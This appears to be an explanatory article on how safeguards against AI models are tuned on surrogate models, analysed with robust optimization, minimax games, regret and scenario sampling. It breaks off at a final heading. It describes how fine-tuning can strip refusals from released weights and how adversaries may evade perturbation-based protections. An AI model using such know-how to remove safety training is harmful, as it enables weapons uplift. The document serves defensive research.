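# Safeguards tuned against surrogate models: what robust optimization does and does not guarantee about an unknown adversary

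## What does it mean to tune a safeguard against a model you cannot see?

Some safeguards against artificial intelligence have to work on a model that the people using them cannot examine. For example, someone who posts photographs online may want them to be useless to a company that scrapes the web for faces, but the company keeps its face recognizer private. The usual approach is to tune the safeguard on models that can be inspected, called surrogate models, and hope that the effect transfers, meaning that it carries over to the hidden model. Robust optimization, the branch of mathematics about choosing well when part of the problem is unknown and may turn out badly, offers a way to study when that hope is justified.

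*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is a tool that makes tiny pixel changes to a user's photos before the user posts them, so that a recognizer trained on those photos fails to match an ordinary photo of the user to their name. The adversary is whoever trains the recognizer, and the user may not know which network the adversary uses to turn faces into numbers.

The owner of a commercial language model faces a different adversary. A rival may collect the model's written-out reasoning and train a cheaper "student" model on it, which is called distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts the probabilities with which the owner's model picks each next word, so that the text stays plausible but a student learns little from it. The owner does not know the student's architecture.

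Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can train them further, and a few steps of this fine-tuning can remove a built-in refusal to help with weapons. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train the weights before release to resist this. The adversary is the fine-tuner, whose data and settings the developer does not know.

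### Safeguard, adversary model, harm

The safeguard, *x*, is whatever the defender chooses and deploys to limit harm, such as a perturbation, a sampling rule, or a way of training weights. The adversary model, *m*, is the AI model that the adversary actually uses, together with the procedure that trains it. The harm, *h(x, m)*, is the loss the defender suffers when the adversary uses *m* against *x*. For a face cloak, it could be the percentage of ordinary photos in which the recognizer still names the user correctly. For released weights, Tamirisa and colleagues in effect use the fine-tuned model's accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for expert knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

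The training procedure belongs in *m* because the same network trained another way can respond quite differently to the same safeguard. With released weights, the procedure is the only unknown, since the developer published the starting point. The procedure also matters for protecting pictures. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that hold the surrogate fixed while computing the perturbation, and one, Anti-DreamBooth, that alternates between updating the surrogate and the perturbation because the adversary's model changes as it trains on the protected pictures.

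The defender has to choose *x* from a set *X* of safeguards that leave the protected thing usable, such as a perturbation people will not notice or text that legitimate customers still want to read. This excludes overwriting a model with noise, which makes it very tamper-resistant, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but also worthless.

A surrogate is a model that the defender can inspect and uses in place of *m*. Fawkes, for example, uses a face recognition model as its surrogate. It takes a photograph of a person who looks unlike the user, then searches for the alteration to the user's picture that brings it closest to that photograph in the surrogate's feature space, within a fixed limit on visible change. This search is routine once the defender has a surrogate. The weakness is that the tracker's model may have a different feature space.

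The natural check is to test the safeguard against a held-out model, one that played no part in the tuning. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), for instance, derives its protection from a single surrogate, a ResNet-18 image network, and tests it against attackers with four architectures trained from scratch. The attackers' accuracy stays between 4.4 and 9.1 percent, compared with 33.2 to 76.3 percent for protections that perturb each picture separately. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models built differently, because one of the four architectures is the surrogate's own and all four are convolutional networks from the 2010s.

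"Adversary model" is easy to confuse with "threat model", which is a list of assumptions about what the adversary knows and can do. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, define a threat model as the formal assumptions of an attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that papers on both attacks and defences have neglected one component of it, the adversary's knowledge. The field doesn't use these terms consistently. In a 2025 taxonomy, the US standards institute NIST describes defences evaluated under "relatively weak adversarial models", meaning weak assumptions about the attacker.

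In the threat model of Tamirisa and colleagues, the adversary has unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, enough for about 500 steps of fine-tuning and far less than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch. It attacks by fine-tuning the model, not by prompting it. Countless adversary models fit that description, since every combination of dataset, learning rate and optimizer gives a different one. A safeguard can therefore fail either against one of these that nobody tested or against an adversary who doesn't keep to the assumptions.

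### How much the defender knows

Security researchers classify an attacker's knowledge of a model as white-box, gray-box or black-box. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows the target's training data, architecture and settings, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Fenaux and Kerschbaum make finer distinctions. They rank knowing the parameters above seeing the scores, and seeing the scores above seeing only the labels, because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores on any input, and anyone with the scores can read off the labels. They also rank knowing the exact architecture above having a list of candidates.

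These ideas were developed for attackers, but they also apply to a defender who wants to know about *m*. A defender with full access doesn't need a surrogate. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025), a protection against face-swapping software, gives a formula for a defender who knows the adversary's identity encoder. If the defender doesn't know the encoder, it uses open-source face recognizers as surrogates.

A defender who can only query a model can submit a protected picture, look at the answer and adjust the protection. Shan and colleagues queried commercial face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, though to test their cloaks and not to tune them, and reported that the cloaks succeeded every time. A defender cannot query a private scraper's model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) observe in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that people who protect their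 pictures against such a scraper will probably never learn whether the protection worked.

Data owners usually have no access at all to the model they want to guard against. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), when someone feeds their pictures to an image generator, owners do not control the service, the underlying model, the prompt or the method of customization. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), which covers pictures that others might turn into video, adds the training data and image preprocessing to this list. Its perturbation, tuned on open models, did better than rival methods on the commercial Luma Ray 3.2 and the large Wan 2.1-14B. However, the comparison used 30 images, and a perturbation can outperform its rivals and still protect images poorly.

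Bose and colleagues give the no-access case a usable form, which they call NoBox. The target is unknown, but it belongs to a known class of models *F*, and one can train representative members of *F* on data similar to the target's. Everything then depends on how much goes into *F*. It may contain the target alone, which is full knowledge, or every network of some broad architecture, which is close to none. (Peng and colleagues use "black-box" for having no access, where NIST's term allows queries, so a claim of black-box protection needs a second look.)

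Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that knowledge of the training data or training process could largely make up for having no access to the model. If this also holds for protections, a data owner who found out what a scraper trains on might be able to protect their data much better.

The last case is a model that nobody has built yet. The defender has nothing to query and may be unable to write down *F*, because the next architecture could lie outside every class that seems reasonable today. *Copying As Defense* (2026) raises this concern for image editors, where a protection designed around one family of models may miss the representations that that family's successors use. Distillation has a milder form of this problem, since the student typically does not exist in its final form when the teacher generates the text.

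### Who moves first

In all three examples, the defender commits first and the adversary chooses afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which, each round, the user uploads pictures and the trainer adds them to a growing collection. The trainer can switch to a new training method at any time and apply it to old pictures, but the user can never alter a picture that someone has already scraped. Old pictures also stay useful for years, because a recognizer trained on a face at twenty can still identify it at thirty. A user who disguised themselves in front of the camera would be better placed, because the recognizer has to be in place first and the user can adapt the disguise to it.

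Model owners have somewhat more room to adapt. They can change a sampling rule later, but not the reasoning a rival has already collected. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that the defender controls only the distribution of emitted text. Developers who release weights cannot correct copies that have already been downloaded. They also cannot study the fine-tuner, who can study the safeguard in full.

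An adaptive adversary sees the safeguard and chooses its model or procedure in response. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish this adversary from an "oblivious" trainer, who knows nothing of the cloak and waits for better face recognition. In both cases, the defender faces a model that the safeguard was not tuned against, but only the adaptive adversary looks for a weakness in the safeguard.

### When the defender is the "attacker"

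Most of the theory that bears on transfer comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. In that literature, the attacker changes the input and the defender trains the classifier. With protective perturbations, the person who changes the input is defending against the person who trains the model. Shan and colleagues still call their users the "attackers". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also follow the standard usage, calling the face scraper the defender while conceding that the scraper is the one invading someone's privacy. Peng and colleagues instead call the data owner the defender. Readers therefore have to check which usage each paper follows.

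The habit of describing attackers as bad and defenders as good may have held back research. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the 88 impact statements attached to papers on adversarial machine learning at NeurIPS 2020. They judged that 38 assumed attackers were bad and defenders good, and that 8 rejected that assumption. They argue that the assumption makes it hard for researchers to think of attacks as tools of protection. The pattern in the wording is fairly clear, but impact statements from one conference are weak evidence that it held back research.

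Once the names are sorted out, a theorem about transferable attacks becomes a theorem about protection. Bose and colleagues study a generator *g* that perturbs inputs and a classifier *f* from a class *F* that tries to label them correctly anyway. Take harm to be the negative of the classifier's loss, so that the protector suffers when the classifier does well. Their minimax result then reads

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{f\in F}\; h(g,f)\;=\;\max_{f\in F}\;\min_{g}\; h(g,f).$$

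On the left side, the protector chooses a rule for perturbing, and the adversary then picks the classifier in *F* that does the most harm under that rule. The order is reversed on the right, so the protector can choose a rule after seeing the classifier. Equality means that the protector does no worse by choosing first, and that the best rule caps the harm from every classifier in *F*, including those the protector never trained.

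For linear classifiers, the optimal generator's rule is to move every input by the full permitted amount towards the opposite class, in a direction fixed by one regularized regression. This single shift is the best available against the whole set of linear classifiers. In general, the rule has to be randomized.

The result depends on demanding conditions: a convex loss, a generator free to use any perturbation within the budget, and a convex class *F*, which neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form. It also shows that two numbers are equal, but not that either is low. And it applies to perturbed inputs given to an already trained classifier, whereas a face cloak acts through the recognizer's training data, and the recognizer is later given clean photographs. The right theory for cloaks and altered model outputs is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model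 learns from. The textbook roles apply directly to released weights, because the developer is the defender and trains a model to withstand attack.

### Three things a defender could minimize

Suppose the defender has surrogates *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. The obvious plan is to make harm small on average:

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x,m_i).$$

Tamirisa and colleagues do this with attacks in place of surrogates. They sample fine-tuning attacks from a training set and minimize the expected damage, with an added term that preserves the model's general ability. *VETO* (2026) does something similar for photographs, combining normalized gradients from two AI image editors into one perturbation. The objective is a simple case of stochastic programming, which dates from the 1950s and assumes that the probability distribution of the uncertain quantity is known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024),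 in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider that assumption unrealistic in many practical settings. A defender who averages over the available surrogates implicitly assumes that adversaries are similar to them and occur in similar proportions.

Robust optimization drops the probabilities. The defender names an uncertainty set *U* of adversary models and guards against the worst of them:

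$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{m\in U}\;h(x,m).$$

*U* might be the list of surrogates or something much larger. Kuhn and colleagues note that treating every member of *U* alike can make the choice too cautious, because an implausible adversary counts as much as a likely one.

Distributionally robust optimization sits between the two. It takes an ambiguity set 𝒫, whose members are probability distributions over adversary models, and minimizes the worst average:

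$$\min_{x\in X}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}\,[h(x,m)].$$

This suits a defender who has some idea how common each sort of adversary is but does not fully trust that estimate. The formula reduces to the plain average when 𝒫 contains only the distribution that weights the surrogates equally, and to the worst case when 𝒫 contains every distribution on *U*, because the worst distribution then puts all its weight on the most harmful model.

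In this invented example, the defender's choice of safeguard depends on the objective. The figures are the adversary's success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender. Models A, B and C are the surrogates, and D is a later model, unseen during tuning.

| Safeguard | A | B | C | Average of A–C | Worst of A–C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
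| S | 50 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 60 |

A defender who minimizes the average over the surrogates picks P, which averages 20, compared with 30 for Q and 25 for S. One who minimizes the worst case picks Q.

Real models can behave similarly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, perturbed images of handwritten digits to fool four classifiers at once. When they minimized the average attack loss, two classifiers had accuracies of about 1 percent or less, but the other two had accuracies of 41 and 35 percent. When they minimized the worst-case loss instead, accuracy fell to about 7 and 6 percent for the second pair and rose slightly, to 2.5 and 0.4 percent, for the first. The share of images that fooled all four classifiers rose from 48 to 90 percent.

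This result was better than the trade-off in the invented table, because mean accuracy across the four classifiers also fell, from about 19 percent to about 4. That can happen because the averaging run minimized mean loss, and a low mean loss doesn't guarantee a low mean accuracy. But both runs used all four classifiers in tuning, so the figures don't show how a fifth would have done.

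## What does a worst-case guarantee promise, and against which models?

Worst-case guarantees rest on the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule between 1939 and 1950. He treated the choice as a game in which the decision maker moves first and a second player, who stands for everything unknown, then picks the worst state of the world. The rule is called maximin when outcomes are gains and minimax when they are losses. Wald invented the second player to express pessimism about nature, but a defender faces a real one when the adversary trains a model after seeing the safeguard.

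Robust optimization grew out of this rule. In 1973, Soyster proposed a model for linear problems that protects against every uncertain coefficient taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, trace the surge of interest to the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others worked out which worst-case problems a computer can solve efficiently. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim examined how much the protection worsens the objective value.

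### The guarantee and its condition

Take a safeguard *x* and an uncertainty set *U*. The robust value *V* is the largest harm that any model in *U* can do:

$$V=\max_{m\in U}h(x,m),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad m\in U\;\Longrightarrow\;h(x,m)\le V.$$

A worst-case guarantee holds for every model in the uncertainty set *U*, however unlikely, and requires no probabilities. It implies nothing about an adversary model outside *U*. One of the field's basic assumptions, which *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) takes from *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski), is that decision makers are responsible for the consequences of their decisions "when, and only when" the data fall inside the set they specified.

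In the invented table of safeguards P, Q and S, the robust value over models A, B and C is 30 for Q and 50 for P. The later model D caused harm of 35 under Q and 70 under P. Neither figure breaks the guarantee, because D was not in *U*.

A guarantee can hold even if the safeguard is not the best one. Every safeguard has some worst-case harm, and optimization looks for the safeguard that minimizes it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) describe this minimum as the "best possible guaranteed value". A defender who searches badly among safeguards gets a weak guarantee that is still true, but one who gets *U* wrong or miscalculates the maximum harm over it may get a false guarantee.

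A list of surrogates alone makes a poor *U*, because an adversary who trains one of the listed architectures from a different random starting point already has a model that is not on the list. Gorissen and colleagues explain that in linear problems the worst case over a set equals the worst case over all weighted averages of its members, so a list covers more than the models on it. They add that this need not hold in nonlinear problems, and it fails for classifiers. Suppose two face recognizers each see two photographs, and a positive score means the right name. The first scores +3 and −1 and the second −1 and +3, so each names one of the two photographs correctly. An adversary who averages their scores gets +1 on both photographs and names both correctly, which raises the harm to 100 percent, although the robust value over the two recognizers was 50 percent.

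### Just outside the set

The guarantee can stretch past the edge of *U* if harm changes smoothly from one model to the next. Suppose there is a distance *d* between adversary models and a number *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the harm done by two models never differs by more than *L* times the distance between them. Take any model *m* outside *U* and any *m′* inside. The harm from *m′* is at most *V*, so the harm from *m* is at most *V* + *L d(m, m′)*. Choosing the nearest *m′* gives

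$$h(x,m)\;\le\;V+L\cdot d(m,U).$$

In *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) look for decisions that perform as required inside the uncertainty set and whose performance deteriorates at a controlled rate outside it.

A defender rarely knows *L* for neural networks, and the first obstacle is measuring the distance between two networks. Networks with different architectures generally have different numbers of weights, so their weights can't be subtracted. Even within one architecture, shuffling a network's hidden units moves its weights a long way without changing its behaviour.

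Training adds to the difficulty because *m* includes the procedure that produces the final network. A small change in the learning rate affects every later update. If each step can stretch a difference by 1 percent, 500 steps can stretch it about 145-fold, and a bound that allows for this soon becomes useless. Harm measured in percent can't exceed 100, so for Q the inequality is informative only while *L* times the distance is below 70. Comparing pairs of trained models can give a lower bound on *L*, but the defender needs an upper bound.

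Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, show how abruptly protection can fail outside the attacks used in training. Their defender trains a classifier and the adversary perturbs its inputs, which is closer to the case of released weights than to that of cloaked photographs. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand perturbations computed from its own gradients, the directions in which pixel changes raise its error fastest. Pixels ran from −1 to 1 and could change by up to 0.2. The worst error under the gradient attacks they tried was 8.5 percent. They then trained a small neural network to produce perturbations under the same limit, and error rose to 95.6 percent. If distance were measured only by the size of the perturbation, the two kinds of attack would be zero distance apart, and no finite *L* could bound the increase in error.

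### Choosing a safeguard at random

Committing first usually costs the defender something. If the defender could see the model before choosing, the harm in the invented table would never exceed 5, since P holds A and B to 5 and S holds C to 5. Choosing first, the defender can do no better than 30, with Q. In general,

$$\max_{m}\min_{x}h(x,m)\;\le\;\min_{x}\max_{m}h(x,m).$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 closes this gap for any finite table, provided that both sides may choose at random and care about expected harm. Suppose the defender chooses between P and S by tossing a fair coin. Expected harm is then 27.5 from model A, 12.5 from B and 27.5 from C, so the worst case is 27.5, below Q's 30. No other mixture does better, because an adversary who tosses a fair coin between A and C causes expected harm of 27.5 against P or S and 30 against Q. The most expected harm the adversary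 can guarantee is therefore also 27.5.

This holds only if the adversary's choice of model does not depend on how the coin fell. An adversary who can tell which safeguard came up uses C against P and A against S, and does harm of 50 every time. The coin is therefore of little use to a developer who releases one set of weights, because the fine-tuner has the weights that the coin selected. It helps more against a scraper who chose a recognizer before collecting the pictures. The owner of a language model could flip the coin again for each answer, but a student model trained on the answers would learn from a mix of both kinds of text, and the harm from that mix need not be the average of the two harms.

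The lower figure also does not guarantee less harm from models outside *U*. Against D, the coin toss gives expected harm of 65, while Q gives 35. The defender gains 2.5 points on the models in *U* but loses 30 on D. The 27.5 is also an average, so a defender who draws once and meets model A suffers harm of either 5 or 50.

### Adversarial Example Games

The minimax result of Bose and colleagues extends this reasoning from tables to classifiers. Their generator *g* takes a picture *v*, its true label *y* and some random noise *z*, and returns a perturbed picture no further than ε from the original. With *ℓ* for the loss of the classifier *f*, which the protector wants to be high, the game is

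$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(v,y,z)),\,y\big)\big].$$

The noise lets the generator treat the same picture differently on different occasions, as the coin did above.

Their Proposition 1 is the equality that lets the maximum and minimum change places. Its proof has three steps:

1. A generator affects the loss only through the distribution of perturbed pictures it produces, so one can treat the protector as choosing a distribution.
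2. The expected loss is linear in that distribution. It is also convex in *f*, as long as *ℓ* is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are.
3. The distributions within reach form a compact convex set, because a generator can use its noise to toss a coin between two other generators. A theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 then permits the exchange.

The proposition needs a generator that can be any measurable function because of the third step. A generator network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce a coin toss between two other generators.

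The class *F* must also be convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its classifiers. Bose and colleagues name two classes that qualify, all measurable functions and linear classifiers on a fixed list of features ψ, which compute a score *w*·ψ(*v*). Averaging two of these linear classifiers averages their weights *w*, which gives another linear classifier on the same features. The linear class describes an adversary who trains only a final layer on top of a known, frozen network, but not one who picks a different frozen network.

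Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex set, because the average of two such networks can require a larger one. The simplest example is a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. One such network can compute max(0, *v*) and another max(0, −*v*). Their average is |*v*|/2, which slopes on both sides of zero. A single unit is always flat on one side, so the average needs two hidden units. Bose and colleagues argue that networks can approximate almost any function and so form a set that is "almost convex", but their paper does not include a proof for networks alone.

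For logistic regression, the best shift against linear classifiers has an exact formula. Labels are +1 or −1, the score is *w*·*v*, and each pixel may move by up to ε. The most damaging move against a given *w* lowers the score for the right label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖*w*‖₁. The best classifier therefore solves

$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot v+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big],$$

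and, if no entry of *w*\* is zero, the best generator is

$$g^*(v,y)=v-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

With *w*\* = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, every positive example moves by (−0.1, +0.1) and its score falls by 0.3. The generator needs no noise here because, once the shift is fixed, the adversary's problem is convex and no other weights give a lower loss than *w*\*.

The version of the game that Bose and colleagues use in practice adds λ times the classifier's loss on clean reference data, because a real adversary wants a model that also works on ordinary pictures. If the value of this new game is *W*, the guarantee is that each classifier in *F* has a loss on protected pictures of at least *W* minus λ times its loss on clean ones. The guarantee is therefore weaker against an adversary willing to accept a higher loss on clean pictures.

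Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, study the largest possible class for a two-class problem, all (Borel measurable) classifiers, and prove that moving first is no disadvantage, even for some non-convex losses. They also show that a single optimal attack is the strongest against every optimally robust classifier. This suggests that transferable perturbations depend more on the data than on any one model, which would favor the use of surrogates, but the theorem covers only optimally robust classifiers. They expect the attack to work on networks that come close to optimal robustness but do not prove it, and computing the attack remains an open problem.

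In their experiments, Bose and colleagues replaced both players with neural networks, so the proposition no longer applied. They trained the generator against one ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It raised error rates on ordinary networks of four other architectures from 7–11 percent to 80–94 percent. Against a network hardened by training on perturbed pictures, a generator that knew the target's architecture raised the error rate only from 12.9 to 21.6 percent. If *F* contains every network of that architecture, a worst-case guarantee must cover the hardened one, so this generator cannot guarantee an error rate above 21.6 percent.

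### When the search misses the worst case

The hardened network also shows how fragile a measured worst case is, since a defender who hadn't tested it would have reported a far better number. In the logistic case a formula gives the maximum over *U*. With neural networks, the defender has to search for the most harmful adversary and stop at the strongest one found. That adversary belongs to *U*, so

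$$V_{\text{found}}\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_{\text{proved}},$$

where the last term is any upper bound that someone has proved. Imperfect search errs in one direction only: the reported harm may be too low and is never too high.

A classifier that resists attacks made against its predecessor can still fail badly when attacked directly. Hamm and Mehra attacked their digit classifier, retrained it on the perturbed digits, and repeated the two steps for 80 rounds. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, the classifier from the first retraining misclassified only 1.1 percent of the digits perturbed to fool its predecessor. Its error rate rose to 81.6 percent when the same attack was run on it directly, and to 89.7 percent against the attack network. After 80 rounds, these three error rates were 1.3, 13.1 and 100 percent.

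What these numbers mean depends on *U*. If *U* contains every perturbation within the limit, all three figures in each series are lower bounds on one robust value, and the first was far off because the search was weak. If *U* contains only gradient attacks, the attack network lies outside it, and the defender made the set too small. The first mistake requires a stronger search and the second a larger set, so readers can't tell which mistake occurred if a report gives a worst-case figure without defining *U*.

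Optimizing the safeguard makes the underestimate of worst-case harm larger. The defender picks the safeguard for which the search finds the least harm, which favours safeguards that stop adversaries but also ones that only keep the search from finding attacks that work. When Tamirisa and colleagues train weights against sampled fine-tuning attacks, the damage those attacks still do is a lower bound on the damage the worst fine-tuner could do with the same 500 steps.

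Robust optimization has long used a similar loop, which Gorissen and colleagues recommend where no exact reformulation exists. The loop solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches for a scenario that breaks the solution, adds it to the list and solves again. It often converges in a few rounds. But it ends with a guarantee only if a failed search proves that no such scenario exists, and a failed gradient search doesn't prove this. The difficulty extends beyond neural networks. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for some problems with quadratic constraints, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

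For a linear problem, the maximum harm over *U* equals the minimum of a second problem, called its dual. Every feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on that maximum, so a solver that stops early overestimates the harm, which is the safe direction for an error. Only an upper bound of this kind is a certificate, and for neural networks such proofs so far cover restricted classes of adversary.

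### What a larger set costs

A defender worried that *U* leaves out a model can enlarge it. The robust value then rises or stays the same, because the maximum is taken over more models. Bose and colleagues prove this for their game and illustrate it with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The best attack on linear classifiers shifts each crescent as a whole. When the classifiers can draw curved boundaries, the best attack instead pushes the tips of the crescents together, and it can force less loss.

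To keep the robust value down while *U* grows, the defender has to give up usefulness, for instance by accepting more visible changes to a photograph or text that paying customers like less. The alternative is to accept weaker protection against the adversary one actually expects. The price of robustness usually means this second cost. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance lost in the nominal scenario, the one around which the uncertainties vary, by hedging against all the others. For a defender who expects model *m*₀ and picks the robust safeguard *x*\*, it is

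$$h(x^*,m_0)-\min_{x\in X}h(x,m_0).$$

In the invented table, a defender who expects model A accepts 25 more points of harm by choosing Q (30) instead of P (5).

Protecting against the worst case can worsen ordinary results only slightly. Bertsimas and colleagues chose portfolios of ten assets from 300 months of returns. A model that treated past returns as exact had a probability of loss at most two to three percentage points lower than that of their better robust versions. After they altered each return at random by up to 2 percent, one of the robust versions always did better. Slight random noise is much milder than an adversary who switches architectures, so the example shows only that robustness may sacrifice little performance when the uncertainty set is small.

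Bertsimas and Sim make robust solutions less conservative by leaving unlikely combinations out of the uncertainty set. Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients. Soyster's method protects against all 100 taking their worst values, while theirs might protect against any 30 doing so. If the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically, the chance that the constraint fails is then at most *e*^(−30²/200), about 1.1 percent. This bound doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because an adversary who chooses a dataset, learning rate and optimizer together to beat the safeguard does not vary them independently.

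One can also fix the acceptable loss first and then find the most robust solution within that limit, as *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) does. This suits data owners, who often know how much distortion they will tolerate but have little idea how large *U* should be.

Some of the performance a defender gives up for a worst-case guarantee does not improve that guarantee. Minimizing the worst case gives no reason to choose between two safeguards with the same worst case, even if one is better against every other model. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy from Iancu and Trichakis, which is to solve a second problem that minimizes harm from the expected adversary while holding the worst case at the robust value already achieved.

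### Regret instead of harm

A large *U* may contain an adversary that no safeguard can stop, and that adversary can then determine which safeguard is chosen. This could happen if the invented table also included a model E against which every safeguard nearly fails. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging options by regret, which here is the harm a safeguard allows minus the least harm any available safeguard would have allowed against the same model.

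| Safeguard | A | B | C | E | Worst harm | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 50 | 88 | 88 | 45 |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 25 |
| S | 50 | 20 | 5 | 89 | 89 | 45 |

A defender who minimizes worst-case harm now picks P for its two-point advantage against E, a model that defeats all three safeguards, and accepts harm of 50 from C. A defender who minimizes worst-case regret picks Q, because the choice of safeguard makes little difference against E but a large one against the other models.

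Regret is the better criterion when *U* includes adversaries that the defender cannot stop and the aim is to do well where the choice of safeguard makes a difference. It is the wrong criterion when the level of harm itself matters, as with help in making weapons, because a low worst-case regret does not usefully limit harm. Q's worst regret is 25, but it still allows harm of 90 against E. Regret also depends on which safeguards are being compared. Adding one that excels against a single model and fails against the rest raises every other safeguard's regret on that model, and can change how the others rank even though nobody would deploy the new one. Calculating regret also requires finding the best safeguard for each model separately, which a defender can attempt for surrogates but not for a model it has never seen.

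## If a safeguard holds against N surrogate models, what follows for the next one?

A defender can draw conclusions about an adversary model outside the uncertainty set by assuming that it and the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population of models. The defender does not need to know the population's probability distribution, *P*. Under this assumption, a safeguard that holds against many draws will probably hold against the next, just as a poll of some voters helps predict how others will vote.

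The assumption is most realistic for released weights, because the developer can write down a distribution over datasets, learning rates and optimizers and draw fine-tuning attacks from it. It is less realistic for photographs, because people who protect them use whichever recognizers they can download, and a scraper chooses its recognizer rather than drawing one at random.

### The scenario approach

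Suppose the defender will accept harm up to a level *t*, such as a recognizer that names the user correctly in 10 percent of photographs. The violation probability of a safeguard is the chance that the next model does more harm than this:

$$V(x)=P\{m:\;h(x,m)>t\}.$$

In the scenario approach, the defender draws *N* models and picks the least intrusive safeguard (the least visible perturbation, for example) that keeps harm within *t* against all of them. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that if the problem is convex and *N* is large enough, the solution fails in only a small portion of all possible cases. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied the method to control systems.

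The simplest safeguard has one adjustable setting, its strength, and each model has a minimum strength that stops it. The defender sets the strength to the highest minimum among the *N* surrogates. The violation probability exceeds ε only if all *N* draws came from the 1 − ε of the population with the lowest minimum strengths, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^*N*.

With more adjustable numbers, the defender can fit the safeguard more closely to the sample. Suppose the defender draws *N* + 1 models and tunes on all but one. If the safeguard fails against the model left out, including that model would have changed the solution. In a convex problem with *d* adjustable numbers, at most *d* of the models can have this effect. Each of the *N* + 1 models is equally likely to be the one left out, so the violation probability is at most *d*/(*N* + 1) on average.

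An average is not enough for a defender who tunes only once, because the sample may be unlucky. In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded the chance of a bad sample:

$$\Pr\{V(x^*)>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right side is the probability of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The two sides are equal for problems in which exactly *d* surrogates always determine the solution, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

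To have confidence 1 − β that the violation probability is at most ε, it is enough that

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\Big).$$

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) gives this simpler condition in work on keeping systems such as a simulated Boeing 747 within set limits. With *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 and β = one in a million, the condition comes to 20 × (13.8 + 10), so 477 surrogates suffice. The exact sum gives about 315. Increasing confidence by lowering β to one in a trillion adds only 276 surrogates to the 477.

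More dimensions require more surrogates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, so the same formula requires about three million surrogates. Using the exact sum only halves this number. Even with three million surrogates, the guarantee would not apply to a pixel-by-pixel perturbation, because the harm a neural network does is not a convex function of the pixels.

The guarantee is also weaker than a worst-case one. In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) know of no clear connection between solving the sampled problem and satisfying every possible case. They can bound the gap between the sampled and worst-case optima if harm changes smoothly with the uncertain quantities, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of those quantities. For a fine-tuner with 20 free settings, halving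 the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many samples.

### Counting the surrogates that matter

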